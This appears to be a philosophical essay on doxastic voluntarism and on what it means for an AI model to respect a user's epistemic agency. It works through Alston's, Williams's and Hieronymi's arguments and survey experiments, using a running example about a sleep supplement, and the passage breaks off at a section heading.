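# Can an AI respect a user's epistemic agency if beliefs are not voluntary?

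## The puzzle: respecting control over something nobody chooses

Epistemic agency is a person's active part in forming, keeping and revising their own beliefs. Philosophers have used the term for several different abilities. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, uses it for how much control people have over the way their beliefs form and change. The philosopher Catherine Elgin puts more weight on activity. According to Harvard University's page about her 2025 book, *Epistemic Ecology*, she sees people who know things as "agents, not mere observers", who treat the positions they accept as starting points for improvement. Olson's *A Case for Epistemic Agency* (2015) has a more modest notion, in which people can train the habits that produce their beliefs but cannot choose the resulting beliefs.

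Some companies that build AI assistants say in published rules that an assistant should respect its users' control over what they believe. It is not obvious what control there is to respect. Doxastic voluntarism is the view that at least some beliefs are under voluntary control, and involuntarism denies it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most contemporary philosophers think that nobody can come to believe something just by deciding to.

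Suppose Maya sleeps badly and asks an assistant whether a certain supplement improves sleep. Some trials found an improvement and others found none. Any reply the assistant gives will probably affect what she believes, and she will not choose that effect.

### Believing and accepting

William Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, treats a belief as a set of tendencies. If Maya believes the supplement works, she will tend to say so when asked and to feel that it is so when she considers the question. She will also tend to draw conclusions from the belief, use it in her planning, act in ways that would make sense if it were true, and be surprised to learn it is false. These are only tendencies, because other things about her can block them (she may be too embarrassed to tell anyone). She has the belief even when she is thinking about something else, so believing is not something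 she does at a particular moment.

Beliefs also vary in strength. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim their credence, and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Someone might have a credence of 1 in "1 + 1 = 2" and 0.85 in "it will rain tomorrow". Alston is uneasy about this way of talking because he is inclined to think that outright belief leaves no room for doubt, but he goes along with it. Degrees matter in Maya's case because mixed evidence is more likely to change her confidence slightly than to turn disbelief into belief. She may well end up undecided, which philosophers call withholding belief. Whether people have voluntary control over their credences is a separate question, which few philosophers have explored, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

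Believing something differs from acting as if it were true. Alston, drawing on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, uses "acceptance" for taking a claim as a premise for reasoning and action, whether or not one feels it to be true. In his example, the captain of a defensive team in American football thinks a run up the middle is the likeliest play, accepts that it is coming and lines up his players accordingly, without feeling sure. Similarly, Maya could judge that the favourable trials are slightly better than the others, plan her evenings around the supplement and recommend it to her sister, while still having real doubts. Taking it for a week just to see what happens would be less than acceptance, since Alston separates accepting a claim from adopting it as a working hypothesis. Acceptance is voluntary, but only within limits. The captain could not accept that the quarterback is about to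 run the wrong way.

Perhaps, then, an assistant need only respect what users accept, not what they believe, but this would cover only part of its influence on them. Elgin's work lends some support to the idea, since she distinguishes belief from acceptance, which she regards as an active attitude that involves reflection and assessment, according to New Books Network's summary of *Epistemic Ecology*. But a reply affects how things seem to Maya before she has decided to accept anything. Alston sees no point in adding acceptance to a firm belief, because the believer already has everything that acceptance would provide. If a reply leaves Maya feeling sure that the supplement works, there may be no further step at which she can exercise control.

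### Four kinds of control

Whether people control their beliefs depends on what counts as control, and philosophers mostly start from a taxonomy that Alston published in 1988.

Basic control, which many philosophers now call direct control, is the kind people have over raising an arm or picturing a pink elephant. They can do these things without doing anything else first. To have this control over a belief, Maya would have to be able to stop reading, decide that the supplement works, and thereby believe it.

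Opening a door is a little different. Willing alone is not enough, because the hinges have to turn, but a person can still do it immediately. Alston calls this non-basic immediate control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a belief that seems to fit. If you have a book in your hand, you can form a belief about the first word on page 3 by opening the book and reading it. Alston nonetheless denies that people control their beliefs as they control doors. Harvard University's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a course handout on his argument, helps explain why. Looking for evidence, as the reader does by opening the book, may give a person control over whether they form a view on a question, but not over which view they form.

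People can also lose weight or learn an instrument through many separate acts spread over months, which Alston calls long-range control. A person who wanted to believe in the supplement could try the same thing by reading only enthusiasts, keeping company with them and avoiding doubters. Alston thinks such projects very rarely produce the intended belief, so he doesn't count them as control over belief. As the Harvard University handout points out, he is assuming that people control something only if they usually succeed when they try. According to the encyclopedia, though, the odds of success are sometimes quite good.

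That leaves indirect influence. Someone who walks to work to save money gets fitter without aiming to. Similarly, someone who spends time with relatives of a different political persuasion, for the company alone, may find their own views shifting. In long-range control, by contrast, a person tries to produce a particular belief. The boundary is blurry, though, because Alston also seems to count deliberate attempts with poor odds as influence. The classic case is someone who is persuaded by Pascal's wager that believing in God is in their interest, and attends mass hoping that faith will follow.

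Most philosophers today would call everything after the raised arm indirect control or influence, because it works by way of some other act, though Alston also called opening a door "direct" control. Hardly anyone denies that people have some indirect control over their beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether people have any other kind, and whether they need it.

### The argument

The puzzle can now take the form of a short argument:

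1. To respect someone's agency over a thing is to leave that thing to their choice.
2. Nobody chooses what to believe.
3. So, where beliefs are concerned, there is no agency for an assistant to respect.

A similar argument appears in the debate about responsibility. Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, describes a sceptic who argues that people are not responsible for their beliefs, because responsibility would require beliefs to be exercises of agency, and they are not. Simion starts instead from the fact that people constantly criticise each other for bad beliefs, and that those criticised defend their beliefs rather than dismiss the complaint as misplaced. Simion takes this to be much better evidence for responsibility than anything the sceptic has against agency, and concludes that beliefs are exercises of agency. I think this argument only partly applies to Maya's case.

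 Even if others may fairly blame her for a careless belief, that does not settle what they owe her while she is forming one.

Someone who accepts this conclusion can also still object when an assistant lies to Maya or harms her. They would only have to say that "respect her epistemic agency" adds nothing to "tell her the truth and don't hurt her". Some philosophers might be content with that. For example, the thesis *Against Epistemic Agency* questions whether the idea of exercising agency directly over beliefs is intelligible, and argues against four common attempts to explain it.

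As it stands, though, the argument relies on two meanings of "choice". If choosing something means having direct control over it, the claim that nobody chooses their beliefs is widely accepted, but the claim about respect is far too strict. Nobody can lower their blood pressure just by deciding to, yet a doctor who slips a drug into a patient's tea to lower it plainly fails to respect the patient's agency over her own body. If choosing also includes slower, less direct control, the claim about respect becomes more plausible, but it is no longer clear that nobody chooses their beliefs, since people shape them by choosing what to read and whom to listen to.

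This defeats the argument as written, but a difficulty remains. With blood pressure, it is fairly clear that the doctor should leave the diet, the pills and the decision about treatment to the patient. But Maya has come to the assistant for evidence, which makes it one of her sources, so it cannot simply leave her sources alone. An account of respect has to cover what the assistant may do as one of those sources.

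Philosophers who defend some kind of agency over belief disagree about which premise to give up. Most of them were writing about freedom or responsibility, so applying their views to respect takes a small step beyond what they say. Going by the summaries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four of them would deny that nobody chooses what to believe:

- Blake Roeber: when the evidence supports believing and withholding equally well, a person can choose either.
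- Brian Weatherson: people voluntarily drop or regain beliefs by taking a possibility seriously or dismissing it.
- Matthias Steup: if actions can be free even though prior causes determine them, so can beliefs.
- Sharon Ryan: being unable to believe an obvious falsehood no more shows a lack of freedom than a driver's being unable to run over a mother and child.

Others would deny that agency over a thing requires choosing it:

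- Pamela Hieronymi: to believe something is to settle the question whether it is true, and a person's control lies in settling it for herself.
- Conor McHugh: beliefs are free in the way that intentions are, because people can revise them in response to reasons.
- Rik Peels: what matters is a person's influence over the things that shape her beliefs, such as the evidence she gathers.
- Simion: believing is a state that involves one's agency, like sitting in a chair or holding a glass, and unlike being tall.
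- Coeckelbergh: whether or not belief is voluntary, people can step back from their beliefs and reflect on them, and they want an active role in acquiring them.

Writers often describe belief as a choice even when their arguments don't require it. Coeckelbergh discusses Claire, a character he borrows from another philosopher, who grew up among racists, came to share their beliefs and later learns that science does not support them. He argues that AI could make it harder for her to change her mind, through targeted propaganda, through a social media feed that gives her only one kind of view, or by making bare statistical correlations the information she encounters most easily. He also says that she can in principle choose her beliefs, but his examples don't depend on that claim. All three influences make it harder for Claire to find or weigh the evidence against what she grew up with, and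 that would be a loss to her even if she had never chosen a belief.

### Why an assistant cannot leave beliefs alone

An informative answer to Maya's question will change her beliefs. If she learns that the trials conflict, she gains at least that belief, and her confidence in the supplement will probably change too. An assistant that strictly followed the simpler rule of not changing users' beliefs could tell her only what she already thought.

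The rule also gives the wrong result when a user is mistaken. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on how well they support human agency as AI assistants. One of the six behaviours scored is correcting misinformation. A simulated user sends a dense paragraph containing one false claim, with no explicit request, and the test checks whether the assistant corrects the claim. Citing Elgin, the researchers reason that a misinformed user's epistemic agency is already under threat, so correction supports it even when it means pushing back. This is a decision about what to count as support, not a finding that correction has that effect, and the researchers acknowledge that definitions of agency remain contentious. Still, the opposite decision would be hard to defend, because it would have the assistant leave Maya's errors uncorrected for the sake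 of her agency.

If changing a belief is not in itself the problem, the way the change comes about might be. Jennifer Lackey, whose work on police interrogation Simion discusses, draws a distinction of this sort. Presenting someone with compelling data goes through their epistemic agency, whereas wearing a suspect down with isolation and lack of sleep bypasses it. Lackey was writing about how interrogators extract confessions, and her cases are extreme. An assistant has many less drastic options. Here are five replies that Maya might get:

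- (a) The assistant reports the mixed evidence, including the trials that found no improvement.
- (b) It reports only the favourable findings, all of which are true.
- (c) It frightens her about what insomnia will do to her, so that she becomes eager to believe in a remedy.
- (d) It agrees that the supplement works, because she has made it clear that she hopes so.
- (e) It gives her a sound verdict on the evidence, without any reasons.

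Suppose Maya's credence was 0.5 when she asked. Replies (a) and (e) might both leave it there, although after (a) she would know about the trials and after (e) she would know only what the assistant had concluded. Replies (b) and (c) might both raise it to 0.8, (b) by giving her true findings and (c) by frightening her. Reply (d) might also raise it, or might only make her more comfortable with a hope she already had.

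## Why beliefs cannot be chosen at will, and possible exceptions

If Maya could believe whatever she liked, an assistant could respect her epistemic agency simply by leaving the choice to her, whichever of the five replies it gave. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people have such a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thought that people can imagine things whenever they wish but are not free in forming opinions, while the Stoic Epictetus listed opinion among the things that are up to us.

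### Alston's challenge

Alston starts his case against choosing beliefs by asking readers to try to believe, right now and just by deciding to, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. To give them a reason to try, he asks them to imagine that they are offered $500 million and want the money much more than they want to believe the truth. Alston is sure that he could not do it and doubts that anyone could.

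Suppose someone offered you $500 million to believe that the United States is a colony. If you failed, it wouldn't be for lack of a motive. You could easily say that the country is a colony, or spend the afternoon acting as if it were, but neither would earn you the reward. Thinking harder about the money wouldn't help either, because the offer is no evidence about who governs the United States.

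But one obvious falsehood can't show much about beliefs in general. Alston extended the point to ordinary beliefs from perception and memory, which seems right, since someone watching the rain can't stop believing that it is raining. Open questions are harder cases, and Alston thought that people who seem to choose a belief about them either have no real alternative or are only accepting the claim, as his football captain does.

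Alston relied on introspection, but philosophers disagree about what introspection shows. Descartes believed experience showed that people can give or withhold assent whenever something is less than completely certain, while Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, believed it showed that nobody can settle an open question by an act of will. It's hard to see how more introspection would resolve this disagreement.

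### Williams's argument from truth

If Alston is right, human beings happen to lack the power to believe at will. Bernard Williams made the stronger argument in 1973 that no possible being could have this power, because beliefs aim at truth. He contrasted believing with blushing, which people can't do just by deciding to, though nothing about blushing makes that impossible.

Buckareff (2014), in *Deciding to Believe Redux*, quotes Williams's argument and gives the philosopher Barbara Winters's reconstruction of it. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

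1. Anyone who acquires a belief at will does so in full consciousness, and regardless of whether the belief is true.
2. Someone who has done that cannot afterwards, in full consciousness, regard the result as a belief of theirs and also think that they acquired it at will.
3. So nobody could think, of any belief they have, that they acquired it at will.
4. If nobody could ever think this, nobody could know that they were able to believe at will.
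5. But anyone who was able to believe at will would have to know it.
6. So nobody is able to believe at will.

Most of the argument's appeal comes from the second step. Suppose Maya decided, for comfort, to believe that the supplement works, and succeeded. Believing this means taking it to be true. But if she remembers why she chose the belief and has no other basis for it, she'll see that she has no reason to think it is true, and it is hard to imagine that she would still believe it.

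Jonathan Bennett replied in 1990 by describing the Credamites, an imaginary people who avoid the problem by forgetting. They can occasionally will themselves into a belief on the spot, then immediately forget how they got it. They only do this with claims for which they already have some inconclusive evidence. A Credamite who wanted to think well of her neighbour might will herself to believe that he had returned her ladder. A moment later she would believe it and assume that the patchy evidence had convinced her.

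The Credamite example is consistent with the first three steps, because no Credamite ever thinks of a belief she currently holds as one she willed. Yet Credamites do will beliefs, so it is possible to have this ability without knowing it, and the fifth step is false. The fourth is doubtful too, since a Credamite might learn about her ability from someone who had watched her use it.

This defeats Williams's argument as he gave it, but the Credamites don't show that anyone could knowingly hold a belief they regard as groundless. They succeed only because they forget at the right moment and because there was some evidence to begin with. Later philosophers have tried to repair the argument without relying on what people know about their own abilities. Hieronymi argues that extrinsic reasons, which show only that a belief would be good to have, cannot settle whether it is true. Philosophers also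 disagree about what the slogan about truth means. *Why Can't We Believe What We Want* distinguishes two readings. In the first, people who deliberate intend to believe only truths. In the second, the constraint comes from psychological processes below the level of intention.

In *The Powers that Bind*, Levy and Mandelbaum (2014) think that people cannot believe at will, but that this is a contingent fact. To form a belief for a reward, a person would have to forget why they had formed it at the moment they formed it, or else come to see the evidence differently. People can't do either directly. A view of the evidence is itself a belief, so changing it at will would raise the same difficulty, and so on without end.

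But learning a skill can let a person do directly what she could once do only indirectly. Levy and Mandelbaum imagine someone with a prosthetic device that responds to brain activity. At first she moves it by imagining some other movement, and after enough practice she just moves it. They think something similar could happen with belief. Going to mass in the hope of faith is slow and unreliable, and when it works, it does so by changing how the evidence looks to the person. Nobody yet knows a quick and dependable way to make the same change, but if someone found one, people might eventually learn to make that change without any intermediate step.

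### When the evidence leaves room

Voluntarism is true if even one belief is voluntary, so its defenders can concede that nobody could pass Alston's test of believing an obvious falsehood for money. Most of them look for other kinds of belief that people can choose, but Ryan questions whether failing the test shows that a belief is involuntary. In her example, a driver could not run over a mother and child even for a million dollars, yet she still drives on freely.

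If Ryan's comparison works, it applies to nearly all beliefs, even obvious ones. But it removes an argument against control over belief without explaining what that control is. The two cases also seem to differ, because the car would turn if the driver could bring herself to decide to turn it, whereas the person who wants Alston's $500 million has already decided to believe and still doesn't. Ryan's analogy therefore gives more support to the view that beliefs can be free without being chosen at will, which is closer to Steup's compatibilism, than to the view that people can choose what to believe.

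Carl Ginet looks instead at people whose evidence is not compelling. A juror decides to believe that the defendant is guilty, and a poker player decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing. A traveller fifty miles from home can't remember locking the front door, and decides to believe that she did. The last example is probably the best, because the traveller can do nothing more about the door, and deciding seems to stop her worrying.

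Alston would say that these people accept something without coming to believe it. That is quite plausible for the poker player, who has to call or fold whatever she believes. Levy and Mandelbaum offer a way to tell acceptance from belief in their reply to the philosopher Keith Frankish, whose proposal is like Ginet's. Frankish holds that someone who has better evidence for a claim than against it can form the belief by adopting a policy of using the claim as a premise when truth matters. Levy and Mandelbaum object that the policy won't immediately bring all the tendencies that go with belief. In particular, the person would be no more surprised to learn that the claim was false than she would have been before adopting the policy.

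Suppose the traveller's neighbour rings a minute after her decision to say that the door is wide open. If deciding gave her a belief, the news should surprise her more than it would have a minute earlier. Levy and Mandelbaum would expect no difference. Psychology experiments could test which prediction is right. If Ginet is right, people could choose many everyday beliefs, since their evidence about things like locked doors and other people's motives is often inconclusive.

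Roeber describes more exactly how evidence can leave room for choice. Suppose you are walking towards a road sign. From far away it is a blur, and you should have no view about what it says. From two feet away you should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber argues that somewhere in between, you pass a point where believing that it says "Exit 15" and having no view are tied, and you can choose either. This is not a tie between two readings of the sign, and nothing in the example lets you choose to believe that it says "Exit 40".

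A case is permissive if the evidence allows more than one rational attitude to a claim. Some philosophers deny that there are permissive cases of the relevant kind. Roeber replies that if they are right, a belief chosen in a supposedly permissive case would be irrational, but not impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this shows that what matters for choice is whether the person thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the evidence allows more than one rational attitude.

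Even if both attitudes are rational, the walker may not be able to choose between them, since her mood or the angle of the light might settle which one she ends up with. Holcot thought that people who find the evidence ambiguous can only suspend judgment. And if Roeber is right, his argument covers few beliefs, because the walker is at the point of balance only briefly and most people's evidence is rarely so even. It covers more if permissive cases are common, as some philosophers think.

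Weatherson claims much more. He describes Mark, who sees a juice carton in the fridge and concludes that there is juice. The carton is empty. Mark blames himself, because he lives in a student house where people often put empty cartons back, and he could have stopped to consider that. Later, his football team, Geelong, is eight goals down with fifteen minutes left, and he won't leave for the cinema in case they recover. When his roommate makes fun of him, Mark sees that a recovery is unrealistic and comes to believe that Geelong will lose.

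Weatherson thinks that both beliefs are voluntary, and that most beliefs people reach by inference are too, though he exempts perception. Danny Frederick goes further and argues that people can doubt any belief they are aware of, because no evidence is decisive, and can restore the belief by dismissing the doubt. The usual objection is that this control is indirect, because considering a possibility is an act and the change of belief is its result. The objection seems right about Mark's belief about the juice. He can decide to think about empty cartons, but how much this weakens his belief depends on how often his housemates leave them. Weatherson cares less than most about the distinction between direct and indirect control, and if indirect control is enough, his examples cover many everyday beliefs.

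Another person can also take part in this kind of control. In the Geelong case, Mark drops a doubt because his roommate laughs at it. An assistant could affect a user's beliefs in the same way by mentioning a possibility or calling one far-fetched.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Peels gives an example in which believing at will looks much more direct. Dr. Transparent can read minds with perfect reliability. He promises you $10 if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will receive $10. If you believe that you won't, you get nothing. So you can form the belief because you want the money, and know that this is why you formed it, without having to regard it as false. Peels lists seven features that philosophers associate with believing at will, and argues that his case has all of them.

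This is a better answer to Williams than the Credamite case in one respect, because nobody has to forget anything. Williams assumed that a belief acquired at will is acquired regardless of its truth, but here holding the belief makes it true.

In Andrew Reisner's version, Alice faces a machine that detects which number, *n*, she believes it will display. If *n* is zero or more, the machine displays *n*/2 + 1, and if *n* is negative, it displays *n*/2 − 1. If Alice expects 10, it displays 6, so her belief is false and won't last once she works this out. The only stable expectations are 2 and −2, because 2/2 + 1 = 2 and −2/2 − 1 = −2. Reisner thinks she could go back and forth between these two beliefs, and either way she would know which number would appear.

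Hardly any real beliefs are like this. Maya's belief that she'll sleep well tonight might be slightly similar, if expecting to sleep well helps her do it. But she asked whether the supplement works better than a dummy pill, and believing that it does won't help make it true. In Richard Feldman's more ordinary example, you can control whether you believe that your office lights are off by going there and switching them off. That only works for facts you can change, and Maya can't change how the trials came out.

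### What people say about choosing beliefs

Since introspection gives conflicting results, some philosophers and psychologists have run experiments. *Choosing and Refusing* (Turri, Rose and Buckwalter, 2018) draws the most confident conclusions. It reports seven online experiments in which about 1,500 people read short stories. In the first, a governor tells his staff that anyone who stays must believe a certain bill will pass. His chief of staff, Mrs. Platters, wants to stay and thinks to herself that she chooses to believe it. This was one of ten versions, each read by different participants. In the others, the governor demanded something else, such as knowledge, excitement or an intention.

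On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), participants' average agreement that Mrs. Platters can choose to believe was 5.58, the highest for any of the ten states. They were much less sure that the choice had worked. Their average agreement that she now believed the bill would pass because she had chosen to was not reliably above the midpoint of 4. In a second experiment, Mrs. Platters chose to believe that humans will soon discover intelligent aliens because she had heard that people who believe this are more satisfied with their lives. Average agreement was 6.0 that she can choose to believe this and 4.97 that she now believed it because of her choice.

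Another experiment varied the evidence in a story about Malcolm, who has planned a party in the park. The forecast gives a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of rain, and Malcolm either chooses or refuses to believe that it will rain. Participants mostly agreed that he believed it when he chose to at 5% (average 5.63), and mostly disagreed when he refused to at 95% (average 2.54). Whether he chose or refused made far more difference than the forecast did. Participants were less willing to accept that he didn't believe it when he could see what looked like rain through the window. Their average was then 3.94, about the midpoint of the scale.

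Turri and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that participants just took the characters at their word. They described Eric, who hears a stirring speech from a governor and chooses, right then, to believe that "we can do the impossible". Participants agreed that he immediately believed he could do something impossible (5.74). When Eric instead announced that he would do something impossible, they tended to disagree that he did it (3.11), so they didn't accept every announcement. In a final experiment, participants could tick "accepts" or "imagines" as well as "believes", and 57 of 60 still ticked "believes".

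Turri and colleagues conclude that believing at will is conceptually possible, because ordinary people would not attribute it so readily if the idea of belief ruled it out. They add that some beliefs probably are voluntary, since people are generally good at judging what others believe. The first conclusion is a fair challenge to philosophers who say nobody can make sense of choosing a belief. The second is much weaker, because Eric had just heard a speech that deeply impressed him, and it may simply have persuaded him.

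It is also unclear what people mean by "choose". Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt replied in 2023 with their own studies, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which participants tended to call a belief chosen even when the person had plainly acquired it by indirect means. So people who agree that Mrs. Platters can choose a belief may not be crediting her with direct control, which is the kind most philosophers deny. Nottelmann and his co-authors conclude that surveys of people who don't distinguish direct from indirect control can't give compelling evidence for either side.

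Turri and colleagues' stories were all about somebody else's beliefs, and this seems to matter. The psychologists Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin ran seven studies, with more than 3,500 participants in total, comparing what people say about themselves with what they say about others. The supplement to their paper, *People believe that others have more voluntary control over their beliefs*, describes one study that used a belief such as that human behaviour is warming the climate. Some participants rated whether they held the belief voluntarily and could choose to believe the opposite if they wanted to, while others rated the same statement about another person who held it.

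Dolan (2020) reports in *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* that people consistently credited others with more control over their beliefs than they credited themselves. This held when the other person had exactly the same belief, and even when that person was a best friend or romantic partner. Participants' explanations suggest why. They were more likely to mention evidence for the belief when judging themselves, and more likely to offer a general view, such as that anyone can choose to believe anything, when judging others.

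So people are closer to Turri's participants when they think about others and closer to Alston when they think about themselves. They usually know their own evidence better than anyone else's, which is some reason to trust their judgments about themselves more, but those judgments don't measure how much control they have. Cusimano told Dolan that other findings in psychology suggest the feeling of low control is closer to the truth, but that the field has not fully settled the question.

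If the difference comes from overlooking other people's evidence, showing people that evidence should reduce it. Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2021), in *Reason-Based Constraint in Theory of Mind*, did this with 939 participants. In one of their four stories, a captain called Jeremiah hears a storm warning from a station that is either very reliable or very unreliable. Participants rated how easily he could come to believe that he would not hit a storm, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). Across the four stories, they rated it harder for a character to adopt such a belief by thinking the matter over when the evidence against it was strong (3.56) than when it was weak (4.26). They also rated how easily Jeremiah could adopt the belief by taking a pill that made him forget how reliable the station was. Here the strength of the evidence made no reliable difference (3.94 when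 strong, 3.83 when weak).

These averages are close to the middle of the scale, so participants did not regard believing against strong evidence as impossible. But they did think evidence limits what someone can come to believe by reasoning. In a later paper with six experiments, *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (2024), Cusimano and colleagues propose that most people think a person can start reasoning at will but can't override its results. Many involuntarists hold a similar view.

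### Leaving the user to choose

If epistemic agency were the ability to choose beliefs, an assistant could respect it simply by letting the user choose what to believe. This is the first criterion the philosophical accounts suggest, and it has some use in permissive cases, where the evidence allows more than one reasonable belief.

Maya's question may be one of them. Suppose the trials make it reasonable either to believe that the supplement helps a little or to stay undecided. Reply (a), which reports the mixed evidence, leaves both options open to her. Reply (b) does not, because it leaves out the trials that make staying undecided reasonable. Checking (b) for false statements would not reveal this problem, since everything in it is true. Reply (e), the bare verdict, is harder to judge. It would leave both options open if the assistant added that a careful reader could remain undecided,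 but not if it presented the verdict as the only reasonable view.

To apply the rule, though, the assistant has to recognise that the case is permissive, and at least one philosopher has argued that nobody can know this. The rule would also be useful if Maya had no direct control over her beliefs. Even if she just finds herself leaning one way after reading about the trials, it's better that she has seen the arguments for both options.

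Suppose Maya asks whether she can safely take the supplement with her heart medicine, and the evidence clearly shows that the combination is dangerous. If the assistant explains this, she will probably believe it, and she will have no more choice about it than Alston had in his British Empire example. On a strict reading, the rule forbids the explanation. On a looser reading, it requires only that she remain free to reject what she hears, but she would be equally free to reject a lie, so the rule would also permit lying to her.

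An assistant that tried to follow the rule anyway might tell Maya that opinions differ and that she should make up her own mind. Maya can decide whether to take the supplement, but not whether the combination is dangerous. Presenting the danger as an open question would be false balance and could get her hurt.

If people can choose what to believe whenever they think the evidence leaves room, an assistant could give Maya more choice by using false balance to mislead her about how strong the evidence is. Withholding the evidence would have the same effect as the pill in the storm story, and so would raising one remote doubt after another until nothing seemed settled. A rule that counts these as improvements has the wrong aim. To decide which doubts are worth raising, the assistant has to consider how likely they are to be right, which the rule doesn't cover.

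It also misses some influences that seem plainly wrong. Suppose the evidence for the supplement were overwhelming, but the assistant frightened Maya into believing in it, as in reply (c), without mentioning that evidence. Only one view would have been reasonable, so the assistant could not have taken away a choice between reasonable views. It would still have given her a poor basis for her belief.

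If the assistant steps back, that doesn't guarantee that Maya will be the one who decides, either. Levy and Mandelbaum describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same film of a rough football game between their teams. The Princeton students saw twice as many fouls by Dartmouth's players as the Dartmouth students did. Presumably none of them decided to see it that way. People's wishes can shape their beliefs without giving them control over the result, so Maya's hope that the supplement works could shape what she believes about it. An assistant that agreed with her, as in reply (d), and called this respect for her choice would only give that hope more influence.

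The gap that Cusimano and Goodwin found could make this mistake more likely. A developer who thinks users are free to believe whatever they like may worry too little about how an assistant's replies affect their beliefs, even if the developer would feel unable to resist the same replies.

An AI may still be able to respect a user's epistemic agency even if the user can't choose what to believe. John Locke, who thought that belief is mostly involuntary, used this to argue for religious toleration. People can't change their religious beliefs on command, so a ruler who threatens them for those beliefs is demanding something they cannot do. But Locke's argument works against threats because threats don't produce belief. Replies (b) and (c) might well produce it, so any objection to them needs a different basis.

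## Making up one's mind, and having one's mind managed

Frightening Maya into a belief might be wrong even if she never had a choice about what to believe. She makes up her own mind if she reads the trials and concludes that the supplement works, but if the assistant frightens her into the same conclusion, it has done much to produce her belief. In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) offers a way to describe this difference. She agrees that nobody can believe at will, but argues that people control their own beliefs in two other ways, one of which is making up their minds.

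### Two questions about a belief

If you believe that the butler committed the murder, people can ask you what shows that he did it, and can object if this conflicts with other things you believe. They can't make the same demands of someone who only imagines that he did it, or supposes it for the sake of argument. In Hieronymi's terms, a believer is committed to the claim as true.

She defines a reason as a consideration that bears on a question, and two questions can matter to a belief. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he is guilty. But suppose your life depends on testifying convincingly that he is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but it bears only on whether that belief would be good to have. The butler's desire for revenge is a constitutive reason for believing him guilty, while the threat to your life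 is an extrinsic reason for believing him innocent.

The evidence and the threat differ in what you believe once they convince you. If the evidence convinces you that the butler did it, you believe that he did it. If the threat convinces you that you'd be better off believing in his innocence, you may still be sure that he did it, because you have only come to believe that a certain belief would be useful.

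A single fact can be a reason of both kinds. Hieronymi imagines having an exam on Wednesday and noticing that today is Friday. That leaves plenty of time to study, so she will probably do well. It also means the weekend is ahead, and she would enjoy it more if she believed she would do well. So we can't tell which kind of reason a fact is without knowing which question someone takes it to bear on. The believer may also be mistaken about what bears on a question. For someone who trusts astrology, a horoscope can be a constitutive reason, though a bad one.

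Occasionally, wanting to believe something is evidence that it is true. In one of Hieronymi's footnotes, you are hiring someone to run an advertising campaign, and you notice that believing a certain candidate is the best would make you feel younger and sexier. Normally that would not be evidence of her ability. But if she caused the feeling, it suggests that she would be good at the job.

### Settling a question and managing a belief

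Suppose you think the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes, and then learn you will have to leave at rush hour. You reconsider how long the drive will take, and your belief changes. Hieronymi calls this evaluative control. You were thinking about traffic, not about your own mind, and once you had a new answer, you didn't have to do anything further to change the belief. Changing your shoes does take a further step, because after you decide to change them, you still have to take them off and put on another pair.

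Even raising an arm leaves a gap between deciding and doing, because your arm might suddenly go numb. Hieronymi thinks that belief leaves no such gap, because answering yes to the question of whether something is true already amounts to believing it, rather than quickly leading to the belief.

A nervous flyer might seem to be a counterexample. She says the statistics have convinced her that flying is safe, yet she grips the armrest and doesn't seem to believe it. Hieronymi's view implies that either the statistics haven't convinced her or she has two conflicting beliefs. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, since any failure to believe will count as a sign that the reasons didn't convince the person.

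People have managerial control over things like cars and coffee cups, which they can act on to get them into the state they want. They can manage their own beliefs the same way, by looking for evidence, changing the facts (as Feldman's office worker does with the light switch) or, in science fiction, taking a pill. Hieronymi also calls this control "manipulative", but she doesn't mean that it is wrong. In a note, she says the word best suits cases in which people bring themselves to believe something without getting good evidence for it.

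### Why usefulness cannot settle whether something is true

With these distinctions, Hieronymi can explain why nobody passes Alston's $500 million test. Slightly simplified, her argument is this:

1. To treat something as a reason is already to take it as bearing on a particular question.
2. When you find reasons convincing, you answer the question you take them to settle, and no other.
3. To believe a claim is to have answered yes to the question whether it is true.
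4. Extrinsic reasons are ones that you don't take to settle that question.
5. So you can't come to believe a claim just by finding extrinsic reasons convincing.

Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, compares asking why people can't believe something for money to asking why they can't subtract two by adding one. An offer of money could at most convince you that the belief would be worth having, not that it is true. You might then decide to produce the belief in yourself, but that would be managing the belief.

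This gives her a different answer to the case of the Credamites, who will themselves into beliefs and then forget how they did it. She accepts that such people are possible, but denies that they believe at will. In her view, they *make* themselves believe, without any intermediate step. Similarly, if you could make soup just by deciding that there should be soup, the soup would still be something you had made, not something you were doing.

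The difference shows when a decision isn't carried out. Suppose a Credamite decides to believe that her neighbour has returned the ladder, and for once her power fails. You could ask her why she wanted the belief, but not why she thinks the ladder is back, because she doesn't think so yet. Hieronymi compares her to a parent who tries to phone home for reassurance that the children are safe and finds the phone dead. By contrast, you can ask someone who has decided on an ordinary action, such as making soup, why it's worth dirtying a pot, even if she never reaches the stove.

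I find this argument more convincing than Williams's because it doesn't depend on what people remember or know about their own abilities. But it rules out less than it might seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hieronymi among the philosophers who take believing voluntarily to mean believing intentionally for a practical reason, and suggests that this requirement may be too strict. Steup, for example, thinks believing intentionally for a reason that bears on the truth would be enough.

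The same limit applies to intentions. A government may see that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, yet see no reason to retaliate if the attack came anyway. It can't form the intention just because the intention would be useful. Hieronymi concludes that people don't lack a power here. They can answer a question and notice that it would be convenient to have answered it differently, but noticing this doesn't change the answer.

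### Does the argument prove too much?

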